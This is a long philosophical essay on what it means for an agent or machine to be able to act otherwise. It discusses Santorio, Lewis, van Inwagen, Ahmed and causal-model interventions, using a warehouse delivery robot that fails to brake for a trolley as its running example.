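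So a single lucky stop would show that the robot had been able to stop on that occasion, but not that it is able to stop at the next trolley. Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, doubts the evidence from the past tense, because "was able to" sometimes implies that the person did the thing, as "They were able to reach the child" normally does. If this implication creates the impression that the lucky robot was able to stop, the impression shows something about the tense and little about ability. The implication would also explain why someone who accepts "the robot could have stopped" after a crash might think "the robot was able to stop" sounds false.

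Boylan's rule doesn't mention trying, which helps it handle the case of Larry and the red sweets. On this view, an agent's options divide up the possibilities that the circumstances leave open. If we hold Larry's phobia fixed, he takes a sweet in none of those possibilities, so he is not able to take one. This answer depends on treating the phobia as a fixed fact. Boylan also accepts that having an option may already involve being able to take it, and like Mandelkern and colleagues, he replies that he is not trying to define ability in other terms.

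### Ability as dependence

Santorio, in *Ability as Dependence Modality*, keeps the possible-worlds analysis and adds a requirement about what settles the outcome. He begins by contrasting "can" with "is able to". If Ava has never thrown a dart, we may say "Ava can hit the target on this throw, because beginners are sometimes lucky." But it sounds wrong to give the same reason for saying that she is able to hit it. Similarly, a statue at the edge of a ledge can easily fall, but we would not say that it is able to fall.

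It sounds just as wrong to say that Ava is not able to hit the target, since she might get lucky. Santorio concludes that being able to do something implies that it is possible, and not being able to do it implies that it is impossible, but neither implication holds in reverse. If ability were simply a more demanding kind of possibility, anything impossible would be something the subject was not able to do.

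He explains the pattern by comparing it with presupposition. "Ben knows that Clem won" and "Ben doesn't know that Clem won" both presuppose that Clem won. Similarly, "is able to" and "is not able to" both presuppose that the outcome depends on the subject, and if it doesn't, neither statement is true.

Two cases support this idea. In the first, Ben is a mediocre darts player whose friend Camille, a magician, will use a spell to guide his dart to the target as soon as it leaves his hand. Ben cannot miss, but on at least one reading "Ben is able to hit the target" doesn't sound true, because nothing he does affects the result. In the second, a baby is leaning out of a carrier in a way that looks dangerous, but the carrier is very safe. "The baby cannot fall" is true, but "The baby is not able to fall" sounds odd, since it is the carrier that prevents the fall.

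On Santorio's account, "S is able to φ" is true if three conditions hold:

1. S does φ in at least one world that the circumstances leave open.
2. S's intrinsic properties settle whether S does φ, given the laws of nature and some background facts.
3. The world in condition 1 is also one of the worlds we use to check condition 2.

Intrinsic properties are those a thing has in itself, such as Ava's muscles and throwing skill. To check condition 2, we consider worlds where Ava has all her actual intrinsic properties and where the laws of nature and the background facts hold. The background facts include whatever triggers the ability, such as an intention to throw. Condition 2 requires that Ava hit the target in all of these worlds or in none of them.

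Santorio illustrates the condition with two equations, in which each quantity is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

*good throw = min(intention, max(skill, luck))*

*hit = min(good throw, favourable conditions)*

Suppose the player intends to throw and the conditions are favourable, so both of those values are 1. If Ava is now an expert, her skill is 1. The larger of skill and luck is then 1 even when her luck is 0, so she makes a good throw and hits the target. If Ben's skill is 0, whether he makes a good throw and hits the target depends entirely on luck.

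Condition 3 deals with a case where a magician takes control of the expert Ava's body just before she throws and moves her arm to produce a perfect shot. Ava's skill would have been enough to hit the target, but in every world that the circumstances leave open, the magician controls her arm. Santorio reports that several speakers do not accept "Ava is able to hit the target on this throw" as true here. Others find it acceptable, so the case supports the condition only weakly.

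The account also answers Kenny's second objection. If Clem reliably hits the board but can't control where, her skill settles that she hits the top half or the bottom half, but not which one. She is therefore able to hit the board without being able to hit either half in particular.

### Abilities without agents

Many other accounts tie ability to actions an agent could perform, and Santorio argues that they give the wrong results in both of his cases. In one, a spell would guide Ben's dart to the target whatever he tried, so the act conditional analysis implies that he is able to hit it. In the other, a baby would stay in its carrier whatever it did, so these accounts imply that "the baby is not able to fall" should be perfectly acceptable.

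He also points out that people say "is able to" about things that do not act. Steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons, and a certain type of coal is able to burn without smoke. People are able to fall asleep quickly or fight off a virus, and neither is an action. As evidence that such sentences are genuine, he reports that a web search for "steel is able to" returned 976,000 hits. Raw search counts are crude evidence, and he acknowledges that some speakers find the sentences jarring. The Stanford Encyclopedia reserves "ability" for agents and their actions. These sentences do not refute that restriction, because it is a stipulation, but they do show that ordinary usage is wider.

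Because the account doesn't require an agent, it can also cover abstract things, such as an algorithm that is able to approximate the solutions of certain equations or a theory that is able to explain all the data. The dependence here is not causal, since an algorithm's mathematical properties do not cause its answers to be accurate. Santorio admits that his formal theory does not yet fully cover such cases. The ordinary framework of possible worlds is too coarse for them, because mathematical truths hold in every world.

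### Keeping out luck

What the background may include determines whether dependence excludes luck. Suppose Ava has bought a ticket for a fair lottery. It sounds wrong to say that she is able to win. But if only people whose names begin with "A" are allowed to win, Santorio thinks we can hear the statement as true. He attributes this to the context adding the drawing of Ava's ticket to the background, so that whether she wins depends only on her name. But if the background may include a lucky draw, it is hard to see why it may not also include Ben's lucky throw, in which case Ben is able to hit the target after all.

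In *Santorio on being neither able nor unable*, Schwarz argues that this freedom leaves the account with almost no predictions. He is able to throw his coffee cup into the air, but his intrinsic properties and the laws of nature do not guarantee that he will throw it. The cup must also be within reach, and he must try. Santorio can include both facts in the background, but the account does not require him to. Schwarz adds that he would be able to jump over the moon if the background included his doing so. This example overstates the problem, because condition 1 requires that he make the jump in at least one world that the circumstances leave open. The objection does hold for the lucky dart, which satisfies condition 1.

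Schwarz proposes that the background should generally include all the true facts about the circumstances, and that the only false things we may add to it are claims about what the subject intends. These restrictions exclude the lucky draw and the lucky throw. But they bring back a version of "if she tries", and they remove Santorio's explanation of the baby, since the background now includes the safe carrier, which guarantees that the baby stays put. Schwarz suspects instead that "able to fall" sounds odd because falling is not something one could sensibly intend to do. "Ava is able to have legs" is odd too. He also thinks that Ben is plainly able to hit the target if he knows about the magician's plan.

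Larry's case shows the effect of including trying in the background. If we hold his phobia fixed, condition 1 fails, because he takes a red sweet in none of the worlds the circumstances leave open. The dependence account therefore never implies that he is able to take one, which improves on the conditional analysis. But whether it implies that he is *unable* to depends on the trigger. If the background includes an intention to take a sweet, he takes one in the worlds we use for condition 2. None of those worlds is open to him, so condition 3 fails, and it is neither true nor false that he is able to take one. We have to leave the intention out to get the natural answer, that he is unable to, although we included it for Ava.

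The robot is an easier case because we can choose a trigger outside it, a trolley in its path, so we don't have to decide whether trying to stop means sending the brake signal or checking the camera images. If we hold the dim light fixed, the robot's program determines that it drives on, so it was not able to stop. If the background instead includes light good enough for a score of 0.8, and the circumstances don't rule out such light, the program determines that it brakes, so it was able to stop. If the background leaves the light unspecified, the robot stops in some of the worlds but not others, and it is neither true nor false that the robot was able to stop.

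## If the system had acted otherwise, would its past have been different too?

On one view, if the robot had braked 3 metres from the trolley, the light would have been brighter just before, so the score would have reached 0.8. On the other, the light would still have been dim and the score still 0.6, but the robot would have braked anyway.

The answer depends on the kind of counterfactual used. A backtracking counterfactual lets the past differ to explain how the supposed change came about, while a non-backtracking counterfactual holds the past fixed until about the moment of the change.

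Whether we backtrack also affects what we conclude about the rest of the evening. Suppose the warehouse lamps are bright only when someone is working in the aisle. If the light had been brighter, a worker would have been there to move the heavy trolley, and the robot would have delivered its parcel. If we backtrack from the robot's braking to brighter light, we may therefore conclude that it would have made its delivery if it had braked. Otherwise, we conclude that it would have been stuck behind the trolley.

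### Keeping the past fixed

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) borrows an example about Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is normally generous, would help him.

Lewis accepts both conclusions, but in different contexts. He calls the first the standard reading and thinks we return to it once nobody is pressing us to explain how Jim came to ask. If someone wonders whether Jim loses anything by being too proud to ask, we assume that yesterday's quarrel still happened and say that he doesn't, because Jack would have refused.

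Lewis has several reasons for treating this reading as standard. When we work out what would have happened, we use what we know about the past, but not what we know about the future. He also wanted to analyse causation in terms of counterfactuals, and if the past depended on the present as the future does, present acts would count as causes of earlier events. Finally, unlimited backtracking would make counterfactuals useless, because we know too little to work out how all of history would have differed.

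In ordinary cases, we keep the actual past until shortly before the supposed event, make the smallest change that brings the event about, and let the laws of nature determine the rest. The change has to come slightly before the event, because a match that stayed a foot away from the box until the instant someone struck it would have to cross that foot in no time.

### Small miracles

Determinism complicates this procedure. Lewis calls laws deterministic if any two worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. If our laws are deterministic, a world with our past in which the robot brakes must violate one of them somewhere.

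Lewis accepts this and calls a tiny, local violation a small miracle. In a person, it might be a few extra neurons firing. The event violates the laws of our world but not those of the world where it happens, because a regularity with an exception in that world is not one of its laws.

Lewis still had to explain why a world with a miracle in it should count as the most similar to ours. He considered a case in which Richard Nixon had a button wired to launch a nuclear attack, with everything in working order. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Kit Fine objected that a world in which the signal fails on its way to the missiles is far more like ours than a world in ruins. The snapped cable in the warehouse raised the same problem. In reply, Lewis compared four worlds in which Nixon presses the button.

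| What happens | Violations of our laws | Exact match with our history |
|---|---|---|
| The missiles launch | One small miracle, just before he presses | Until just before he presses |
| He presses with no miracle | None | Never, even in the remote past |
| The signal fails | Two small miracles | Until just before he presses; afterwards his fingerprints and memories remain |
| The signal fails and every trace vanishes | One small miracle and one vast one | At all times except a brief interval |

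If the world in which the missiles launch is to be the closest, the standards of similarity must have this order of importance:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of exact match as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters we care about.

The vast cover-up fails the first standard. The world without a miracle fails the second because it never matches ours exactly. The world with two small miracles fails the third because its extra miracle produces only an approximate match with ours.

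Therefore, in the closest world where the robot brakes, the warehouse's history matches its actual history until just before the braking. Then a small miracle occurs, meaning an event that violates the actual laws of nature, such as a stray current in the brake controller. The robot stops 2 metres short of the trolley, and the light is still dim. Worlds in which the cable then snaps are further away, because they need another miracle.

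Lewis's standards of similarity between worlds don't mention earlier or later times. He explained the difference between past and future by arguing that a small miracle can make a world depart from ours, but only an enormous one can bring it back to an exact match, because any event quickly leaves many traces. Elga disputes this in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*. Irreversible processes such as a collision depend on the exact arrangement of countless particles. If we changed the aftermath very slightly and ran the laws backwards, we would get a bizarre past in which the wreckage formed without the collision. A small miracle could join that past to our exact future, so Lewis's standards don't always favour keeping the past the same.

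Elga's objection affects Lewis's explanation more than the procedure of keeping the actual past and changing something just before the event. Lewis thought that procedure worked well in ordinary cases. He wanted a more general theory because the procedure can't handle suppositions that aren't about a particular time, such as kangaroos having no tails, and because it would rule out time travel by definition.

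### The consequence argument

If determinism is true, acting otherwise would have required a different past or a violation of the laws of nature. Incompatibilists argue that nobody has control over the past or the laws. Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known version of this "consequence argument" in 1983, and Sekatskaya and Schurz set it out in full in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*.

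Take a man who keeps his hand in his lap at noon. Let *P₀* describe the complete state of the world at some moment in the distant past, let *L* state all the laws of nature, and let *P* say that he keeps his hand in his lap. To say that nobody has a choice about something means that it is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. The argument uses two rules:

- **Alpha:** Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.
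- **Beta:** If nobody has a choice about *p*, and nobody has a choice about "if *p* then *q*", then nobody has a choice about *q*.

Beta sounds plausible. If nobody has a choice about whether the dam bursts, or about whether the valley floods if it does, then nobody seems to have a choice about the flood. The argument then runs:

1. Necessarily, if *P₀* and *L* are both true, then *P* is true. This is determinism.
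2. So, necessarily, if *P₀* is true, then if *L* is true, *P* is true. This restates step 1.
3. Nobody has a choice about step 2's conditional, by Alpha.
4. Nobody has a choice about *P₀*, because the past is fixed.
5. So nobody has a choice about "if *L* then *P*", by Beta.
6. Nobody has a choice about *L*, because the laws are fixed.
7. So nobody has a choice about *P*, by Beta.

The same reasoning applies to everything anyone does.

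Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a fault in Beta. Suppose a man has a fair coin that he never tosses. The coin does not land heads, and nobody has a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta together then imply that nobody has a choice about the coin landing neither heads nor tails. But the man does have a choice, because he could toss it. The example resembles Kenny's red and black cards.

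Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed his definition. Under the new definition, nobody has a choice about a truth only if it holds in every outcome that anyone could ensure. The man could ensure a toss, and a toss might land heads, so he has a choice about whether the coin lands heads. Most compatibilists who accept some repaired version of Beta therefore reject either the premise that nobody has a choice about the past or the premise that nobody has a choice about the laws.

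### Lewis on breaking the laws

Lewis rejected the premise about the laws in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). He held that even if determinism is true, the man was able to raise his hand. If he had raised it, the past would have been the same until just before noon, and a law would therefore have been broken. This seems to give the man a superhuman power, but Lewis distinguished two claims about him:

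- **The strong claim:** He was able to break a law.
- **The weak claim:** He was able to do something such that, if he had done it, a law would have been broken.

The strong claim is true only if the violation would have been the agent's act or something the act caused. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would be able to break a law in this sense, and Lewis agreed that nobody can. But raising a hand neither violates a law nor causes a violation. The miracle would have been a few neurons firing slightly earlier, which would have caused the hand to rise, so Lewis accepted only the weak claim.

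The premise that nobody has a choice about the laws can then mean two things. If it means only that nobody is able to break a law in the strong sense, Lewis accepts it, but it does not follow that the man was unable to raise his hand. If it also means that nobody is able to break a law in the weak sense, the conclusion follows, but compatibilists have no reason to accept the premise.

Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, identifies a principle that Lewis has to deny: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. The principle is false as stated, because I can raise my hand, and it would still be Tuesday if I did, but I can't make it Tuesday. An incompatibilist could avoid this counterexample by limiting the principle to things that would otherwise not have been the case. Lewis must reject that version too, since no law would have been broken if the man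 had kept his hand in his lap.

Van Inwagen replied that even the weak claim is incredible, because it implies that ordinary people have the power to perform miracles. As Sekatskaya and Schurz point out, "broken" makes the claim sound stranger than it is. The two worlds have slightly different laws, so nobody in the other world sees a law fail.

Helen Beebee's *Local Miracle Compatibilism* raises an objection that is harder to answer. Lewis's reply depends on the miracle coming before the act, but nothing in his account guarantees that. The second standard of similarity favours the longest possible exact match with our world, so the miracle comes as late as possible. In the closest world, the miracle might be the act itself, and then the agent would have broken a law in the strong sense. In the robot's case, the latest possible departure from our world would leave everything unchanged up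 to and including the score of 0.6, and sending the brake signal would then be the unlawful event.

In a later abstract, *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee agrees with Lewis, against van Inwagen, that free action in a deterministic world doesn't require the ability to perform miracles. But Lewis thinks a law is roughly a regularity that belongs to the simplest and most informative summary of everything that happens, and Beebee argues that on this view he can't rule out that we have that ability. She thinks the solution is a broadly conditional account of ability, which incompatibilists tend to reject. So Lewis's reply may show that the consequence argument is inconclusive, but it doesn't establish what the man was able to do.

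### Letting the past differ

A compatibilist can instead say that the past would have been different. The man's raising his hand would not have caused the change. It would only have been true that, if he had raised it, the world had been different all along. Sekatskaya and Schurz build an account of ability on this idea. On their account, an agent could have done otherwise if it does otherwise in some possible world that meets these conditions:

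1. Its laws are deterministic and the same as ours.
2. Its past differs from ours at every time.
3. The agent has the same "personality frame", which includes its powers of reasoning, lasting character, skills and deepest desires.
4. Some of the agent's passing desires differ in a way that fits this frame.
5. The outside facts that helped cause the actual act are the same just before it.

The last three conditions limit how the past may differ. You could have ordered a different meal yesterday, since a slightly different history could have given you a different appetite in the same restaurant. Ben could not have swum to the child, because the ropes are outside facts and stay where they are. A man who gives his wallet to an armed robber could not freely have refused if his desire to stay alive is part of his frame. Larry could not have taken a red sweet, because his phobia is part of his frame.

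Larry's case shows a weakness in this account. We put his phobia in the frame because it is irresistible, but an irresistible impulse is one that a person is unable to resist. Sekatskaya and Schurz are right that it is an empirical question which impulses are irresistible, but anyone investigating it must already know what it means to be able to resist. The account may therefore depend on an unexplained notion of ability, as the conditional accounts did.

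Sekatskaya and Schurz also offer a version in which the past matches ours until some time before the act, when a small miracle changes one of the agent's desires. The restrictions on the agent and its surroundings stay the same. They answer Beebee by requiring the miracle to come before the act. This requirement works as a stipulation, but it no longer follows from general standards of similarity.

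They say that primitive robots are not free because they have no personality frame. Even if we count the delivery robot's program as one, their conditions imply that the robot could not have stopped. The dim light helped cause it to drive on, so we have to keep the light dim when we consider whether it could have stopped, and the program makes the robot drive on in dim light. On their account, the backtracking counterfactual "If the robot had braked, the light would have been brighter" is no evidence that the robot was able to brake, even if it is a good counterfactual.

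Cian Dorr also rejects miracles, but on his view the past would have differed much less noticeably. As Kment describes the view in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the closest worlds obey our laws perfectly, so under determinism they differ from ours throughout the past, but the differences may be very small. The lamps in the warehouse could be just as dim and the previous week's records identical, while a few particles had always been arranged slightly differently. That difference could lead a stray current to reach the brakes without breaking any law.

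A crash investigator may reach the same answer on Dorr's view as on Lewis's, because on both views the light is dim and the robot stops in time. Dorr's view requires a possible past that stays almost exactly like ours for billions of years and then departs from it at the right moment. Lewis doubted that there is such a past, because small differences between deterministic worlds tend to grow, but whether there is one depends on the physics.

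### Several futures at the level of agents

Christian List argues that an agent can have several possible futures even if the physical world has only one. In *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise* (2014), he distinguishes the world's complete physical state from the state we describe when we use beliefs, options and intentions to explain what agents do. Many different physical states correspond to the same state of this second kind. Each physical state may have only one possible future, but those futures can differ. If they do, the facts about the agent and its situation leave more than one act open.

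Suppose we change the robot so that its program makes a slower, more exact check on every tenth image, and that this check would score the trolley at 0.9 even in dim light. The robot takes five images in the second it has for braking, so whether one of them gets the exact check depends on an internal counter. If we describe only the program, the light and the trolley, the robot may brake or drive on, but once we add the counter's position, only one of these is possible.

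An incompatibilist will reply that the second possibility appeared only because we left something out. List denies that this openness merely reflects our ignorance. He argues that agency exists only at the higher level, and that if our best explanations of what people do treat them as choosing between options, we have good reason to think those options are real. This argument is more convincing about people than about the robot. An engineer explaining the crash would read the counter, and the best explanation would then leave only one possibility open. We would also have to explain what gives the robot any more control over its counter than a die has over how it lands.

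List applies the same approach to machines in a later paper, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He argues that we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat a system as an agent that has intentions, chooses between alternatives and controls its actions, and should not look for randomness in its algorithms or ask whether we can predict what it will do. By this test, a deterministic program could have free will. The delivery robot probably doesn't, because we can explain its behaviour by its braking threshold without mentioning choice.

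### Betting on the Past

Holding the past fixed may also give odd results about what an agent should do. Ahmed (2010) constructs a bet to show this in *Causal Decision Theory is False*, and calls it "Betting on the Past" in his later book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

Billy offers a woman two bets on a proposition P. She takes one by raising her hand and the other by lowering it. P says that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. She is certain that determinism is true and that she can't affect the distant past. The payoffs are:

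| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Causal decision theory tells people to choose the act with the best expected results, and it usually calculates these with non-backtracking counterfactuals. If she had moved her hand differently, the world in 10 million BC would have been the same. P would therefore have had the same truth value, so the theory uses one probability for P, which we can call *p*, to assess both acts:

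*Raise: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1*

*Lower: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10*

Raising her hand is $9 better whatever *p* is, so the theory recommends it. But given determinism, if she raises her hand, the ancient past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she is certain to lose $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she is certain to win $1.

The error comes from two entries in the table. She can win $10 only by raising her hand when the past and the laws determined that she would lower it, and she can lose $10 only in the opposite case. Both would require a miracle, and she is certain there won't be one. Ahmed concludes that raising her hand amounts to betting against the laws of nature.

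A causal decision theorist might delete the two impossible entries, after which lowering her hand is clearly better. Ahmed replies that the theory doesn't allow this, because it assesses an act by what would happen if she did it, and on the standard reading, one of the acts she is considering would involve a miracle. The theorist might instead say that her act influences the distant past. But then everything we do would influence every past event that helped determine it, and Ahmed doubts that anyone who says this is still talking about causation.

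Rejecting determinism doesn't help much either. Suppose the laws only make it 80 per cent likely that the ancient past matches her choice, and every $10 gain or loss becomes $3. Under causal decision theory, she should still raise her hand, which now loses 20 cents on average, while lowering it gains 20 cents.

Several replies try to keep causal decision theory but change the counterfactuals it uses. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren trace the problem to the standard reading, on which the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise. They suggest either adding impossible worlds, where contradictory facts can both hold, or rewording the bets with terms that pick out the same thing in every world. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, also starts from the problem with counterfactuals and defends a version of the theory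 that gives context a larger role.

Dorr's view solves the problem with this bet. If the agent had lowered her hand, the past would have differed in a way that lawfully led to that act, and P would have been true. But Kment changes the bet so that P is about the *actual* state of the world yesterday at noon, regardless of what that state would have been if she had acted differently. On Dorr's view, the laws would be the same whichever way she moved her hand, so the new P would keep its truth value. The calculation with *p* then applies again and recommends raising her hand. We can therefore construct a losing bet whether we allow the laws or the past to differ.

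Wolfgang Schwarz finds the original bet less convincing. *Fixing the Past and the Laws* argues that Ahmed's informal presentation is misleading because it describes P as the proposition that the past causes her to lower her hand. That implies that she will lower it, so it isn't clear that P is beyond her control. But Schwarz agrees with Ahmed about a similar bet on whether certain deterministic laws are true. In *Decision-making under determinism*, he traces the difficulty to the idea that we should hold fixed whatever we can't causally affect. We can't affect the past or the laws, but together they settle what we will do, so we can't hold both fixed and still compare different choices.

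Kment's own solution is to hold both fixed and assess each act assuming that it is compatible with them. We then consider her lowering her hand only in cases where the past led her to lower it, and raising it only in cases where the past led her to raise it. On this theory, she should lower it. When the facts she can't affect don't determine her choice, his theory agrees with causal decision theory. Philosophers still disagree about whether any theory can get all the cases right. Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* argues that a wide range of theories can't give both answers he finds attractive in a pair of cases, the first of which is a bet on deterministic laws.

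The bet also bears on what she could have obtained. Suppose she lowers her hand and wins her dollar. P was true, so on the standard reading a friend can say, "If you had raised your hand, you would have won ten." But everyone who raises a hand in that game loses a dollar, so even if the friend's remark is true, it would be a bad reason to raise her hand next time.

### Could the robot have acted safely?

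The bet is unusual because its payoffs depend on how the past determines the choice. In the collision, by contrast, braking would have had the same effect on the wheels whatever had triggered it, so we can hold the past fixed when asking what braking would have done. This tells us whether braking was a safe response, but not whether the robot was able to brake, because we are imagining an event that the robot's actual workings would never produce.

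On the backtracking reading, if the robot had braked, it would most likely have been because the light was better. Knowing this is useful to a manager who wants to prevent the next crash. But this reading is a poor way to measure the benefits of braking, because the worker would also have been in the aisle if it had been well lit, and the robot would get credit for a delivery that braking alone would not have made possible.

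If we hold both the past and the laws of nature fixed, no deterministic system could have acted more safely than it did. Lewis and the defenders of backtracking each give a reason not to hold both fixed. If either reason is good, determinism alone does not show that the robot was unable to stop, though its program and the dim light still might.

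## What does intervening in a causal model show about ability?

To find out whether the program and the dim light left the robot unable to stop, we have to separate what each of them contributed. A causal model lets us do this. It consists of a set of variables, with an equation for each variable that has causes in the model. For the robot, three equations are enough:

- *S := 0.6 if L is dim, and 0.9 if L is bright*
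- *B := 1 if S ≥ T, and 0 otherwise*
- *A := 1 if B = 1 and D < 3, and 0 otherwise*

L is the light, S is the detector's score, T is the braking threshold and D is the stopping distance in metres. B is 1 if the robot brakes 3 metres from the trolley, and A is 1 if it avoids the trolley. On the evening of the collision, L was dim, T was 0.8 and D was 1.

Equations like these are called structural equations. Gallow, in *A Theory of Structural Determination*, writes them with ":=" because, unlike ordinary equations, they have a direction. Brightening the lamp raises the score, but typing a score of 0.9 into the robot's memory does not brighten the lamp.

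L, T and D have no equations, so we have to supply their values. Such variables are called exogenous, meaning their causes lie outside the model. An exogenous variable can still be part of the robot, as T is, since it is a line in the robot's program.

### Setting a variable by hand

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for changing one variable and leaving everything else to run as before. To compute *do(B = 1)*, we delete the equation for B, write "B = 1" in its place and keep all the other equations. Pearl answers questions about what would have happened in three steps:

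1. Infer the exogenous values from what we know about the actual case.
2. Make the change by replacing the equation for the variable in question.
3. Recompute everything that depends on that variable.

In the robot's case, the log shows a score of 0.6, so the light must have been dim, and the program shows that T was 0.8. But we can't infer D from the crash, because the robot never braked and would have hit the trolley on any floor. To find D, someone has to check the floor for oil.

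To model a dry floor, we replace the second equation with "B = 1" and recompute. The score is still 0.6, because nothing that affects it has changed. Since B is 1 and D is less than 3, A is 1, so the robot avoids the trolley. With oil on the floor, D is 4 and A is 0. The table also shows what happens if we change the threshold or the light.

| Change | Score | Does it brake? | Dry floor | Oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
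| None | 0.6 | No | Hits the trolley | Hits the trolley |
| *do(B = 1)* | 0.6 | Yes | Stops in time | Hits the trolley |
| *do(T = 0.5)* | 0.6 | Yes | Stops in time | Hits the trolley |
| *do(L = bright)* | 0.9 | Yes | Stops in time | Hits the trolley |

### What counts as an intervention

Not every way of making the robot brake has the effects that the table predicts for *do(B = 1)*. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward set out conditions that a change must meet to count as an intervention on one variable, X, for the purpose of finding out whether X affects another variable, Y. Roughly, they are:

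1. The intervention causes X to take its new value.
2. While it lasts, X no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. It affects Y only by way of X.
4. It is statistically independent of anything else that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.

A technician who overrides the program by sending a radio signal straight to the brakes is intervening on braking. Brightening the lamp also makes the robot brake, but it fails the second condition because the program still controls the brakes. An emergency stop that scatters sand under the wheels fails the third, because the sand itself shortens the stopping distance. If the technician sends the signal only on evenings when the floor is dry, the fourth condition fails, and a series of these tests would make braking look more effective than it is.

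Gallow makes a similar distinction with a bathroom scale. Resetting the scale to zero is an intervention on its reading. Lifting the person off also makes it read zero, but this isn't an intervention on the reading because it works through the ordinary link between weight and reading. Putting a dead five-pound rat on the scale to keep the person off isn't a proper intervention on the weight either, because the rat changes how the reading depends on the person's weight.

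Woodward's conditions use the notion of cause, so they cannot explain causation to someone who has no grasp of it. But they do not mention what anyone is able to do. An intervention need not be something a person could carry out, so using interventions to study ability does not by itself reintroduce the circularity of the conditional accounts.

The calculations also assume that the intervention leaves the other equations unchanged, a property called modularity. A real robot might not have this property. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 makes the robot brake at shadows all day, and by evening its brakes are so worn that it needs 4 metres to stop. The threshold then affects D, and the calculation for *do(T = 0.5)* is wrong. In Gallow's terms, a model with the same variables and an extra link from T to D "eclipses" the original model.

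Many philosophers think structural equations summarise counterfactuals, such as "if the robot had braked, it would have avoided the trolley". Gallow objects that these counterfactuals could all be true now but stop being true after an intervention. On his account, an equation is correct if it holds throughout a range of possible worlds, and changing the other variables, however many times, never takes us outside that range. Intervening on braking takes us outside the range for the braking equation but keeps us inside the ranges for the other equations.

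### Backtracking in the same model

We can also use the model to evaluate backtracking counterfactuals. Huber (2023), in *Causality, Counterfactuals, and Belief*, distinguishes these from interventionist counterfactuals by what we hold fixed. We hold the causal structure fixed for both kinds, and for an interventionist counterfactual we also hold fixed everything causally upstream of the supposed event.

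We therefore backtrack from the robot's braking by keeping all three equations and looking for exogenous values that make B equal to 1. Either bright light or a threshold of 0.6 or less would give that result. If we treat the program as fixed, only the light can differ, so we conclude that if the robot had braked, the light would have been bright and the score would have been 0.9.

On a dry floor, the robot stops in time whether we intervene or backtrack. Adding the worker to the model shows why the two methods disagreed about the delivery. The worker's presence determines both the light and whether the trolley moves. Backtracking changes whether the worker is present, while *do(B = 1)* does not.

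McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that a barometer misleads in the same way. If it had shown a higher pressure because the pressure was higher, there would have been no storm. But forcing the needle up would not have stopped the storm. The needle's position and the storm share a cause, as do the bright light and the trolley's absence.

Sometimes a counterfactual does not specify which change to make to the causal model. *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, by Lassiter, begins with Einstein's remark that if he were not a physicist, he would probably be a musician. We cannot apply the *do*-operator until we know which other profession to give him. Lassiter proposes weighting each way of making the "if" clause true by how likely it is, given what we know about the causes.

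His main example is a firing squad. A colonel gives the order, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. Suppose each rifle had an independent one-in-ten chance of jamming. If the riflemen had not both fired, how likely is it that one of them would still have fired? The chance that only the first fires is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance that only the second fires is also 0.09. The chance that neither fires is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. These add up to 0.19, so the probability that one of them would still have fired is 0.18 ÷ 0.19, or about 95 per cent.

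The same weighting can guide backtracking. If the lamps are bright on many evenings but an engineer changes the threshold only once a year, then the lamps would probably have been brighter if the robot had braked. But likelihood is a poor guide to ability, because people are able to do many things they are very unlikely to do. Having one unlikely alternative is enough to be able to do otherwise.

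### Why setting the action is not enough

The intervention *do(B = 1)* cannot show that the robot was able to brake, because it deletes the equation that describes how the robot decides whether to brake.

The calculation gives the same result even if someone unplugs the robot's camera. The score is then always zero, so the robot never brakes, but after *do(B = 1)* it still stops a metre later. If this were enough for the ability to avoid trolleys, a robot that cannot detect them would have that ability. The conditional analysis fails for the comatose Betty in the same way, because it ignores whatever prevents her from trying.

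To test for ability, we have to change something upstream of the action and let the robot's own equations produce the braking. Both *do(L = bright)* and *do(T = 0.5)* meet this requirement, and neither makes the robot without a camera brake. But they show different things, because the light is part of the robot's circumstances, while the threshold is part of the robot.

Brightening the light does not change the robot. If the robot brakes for trolleys whenever the light is good, it has a general ability to stop for them in good light. Like Ben's ability to swim, this general ability does not give it the specific ability it needed, which was to stop in dim light.

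Lowering the threshold leaves the circumstances as they were, which is what we want when asking about a specific ability. But the robot never changes its own threshold, so an engineer would have to do it, and the result would show what a modified robot could have done in the same light.

The answer would be different if the robot changed the threshold itself. Suppose it has a cautious mode that lowers T to 0.5, and it often switches into this mode when its planning program calculates that it has time to spare. On the evening of the collision it had plenty of time, but the program had rounded a figure down and left the mode off. If we keep the light dim, set the mode to "on" and leave the equations unchanged, T is 0.5, the score is 0.6, and the robot brakes. We changed an internal state that the robot often enters by itself, so we have a much better case for saying that it was able to stop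 in that light.

We can test whether a system has the specific ability to do something by changing an internal state that it ordinarily varies, while keeping its circumstances as they actually are. The system has the ability if this change would lead it to do that thing through its own unchanged workings. In dim light, the ordinary robot fails this test and the robot with a cautious mode passes.

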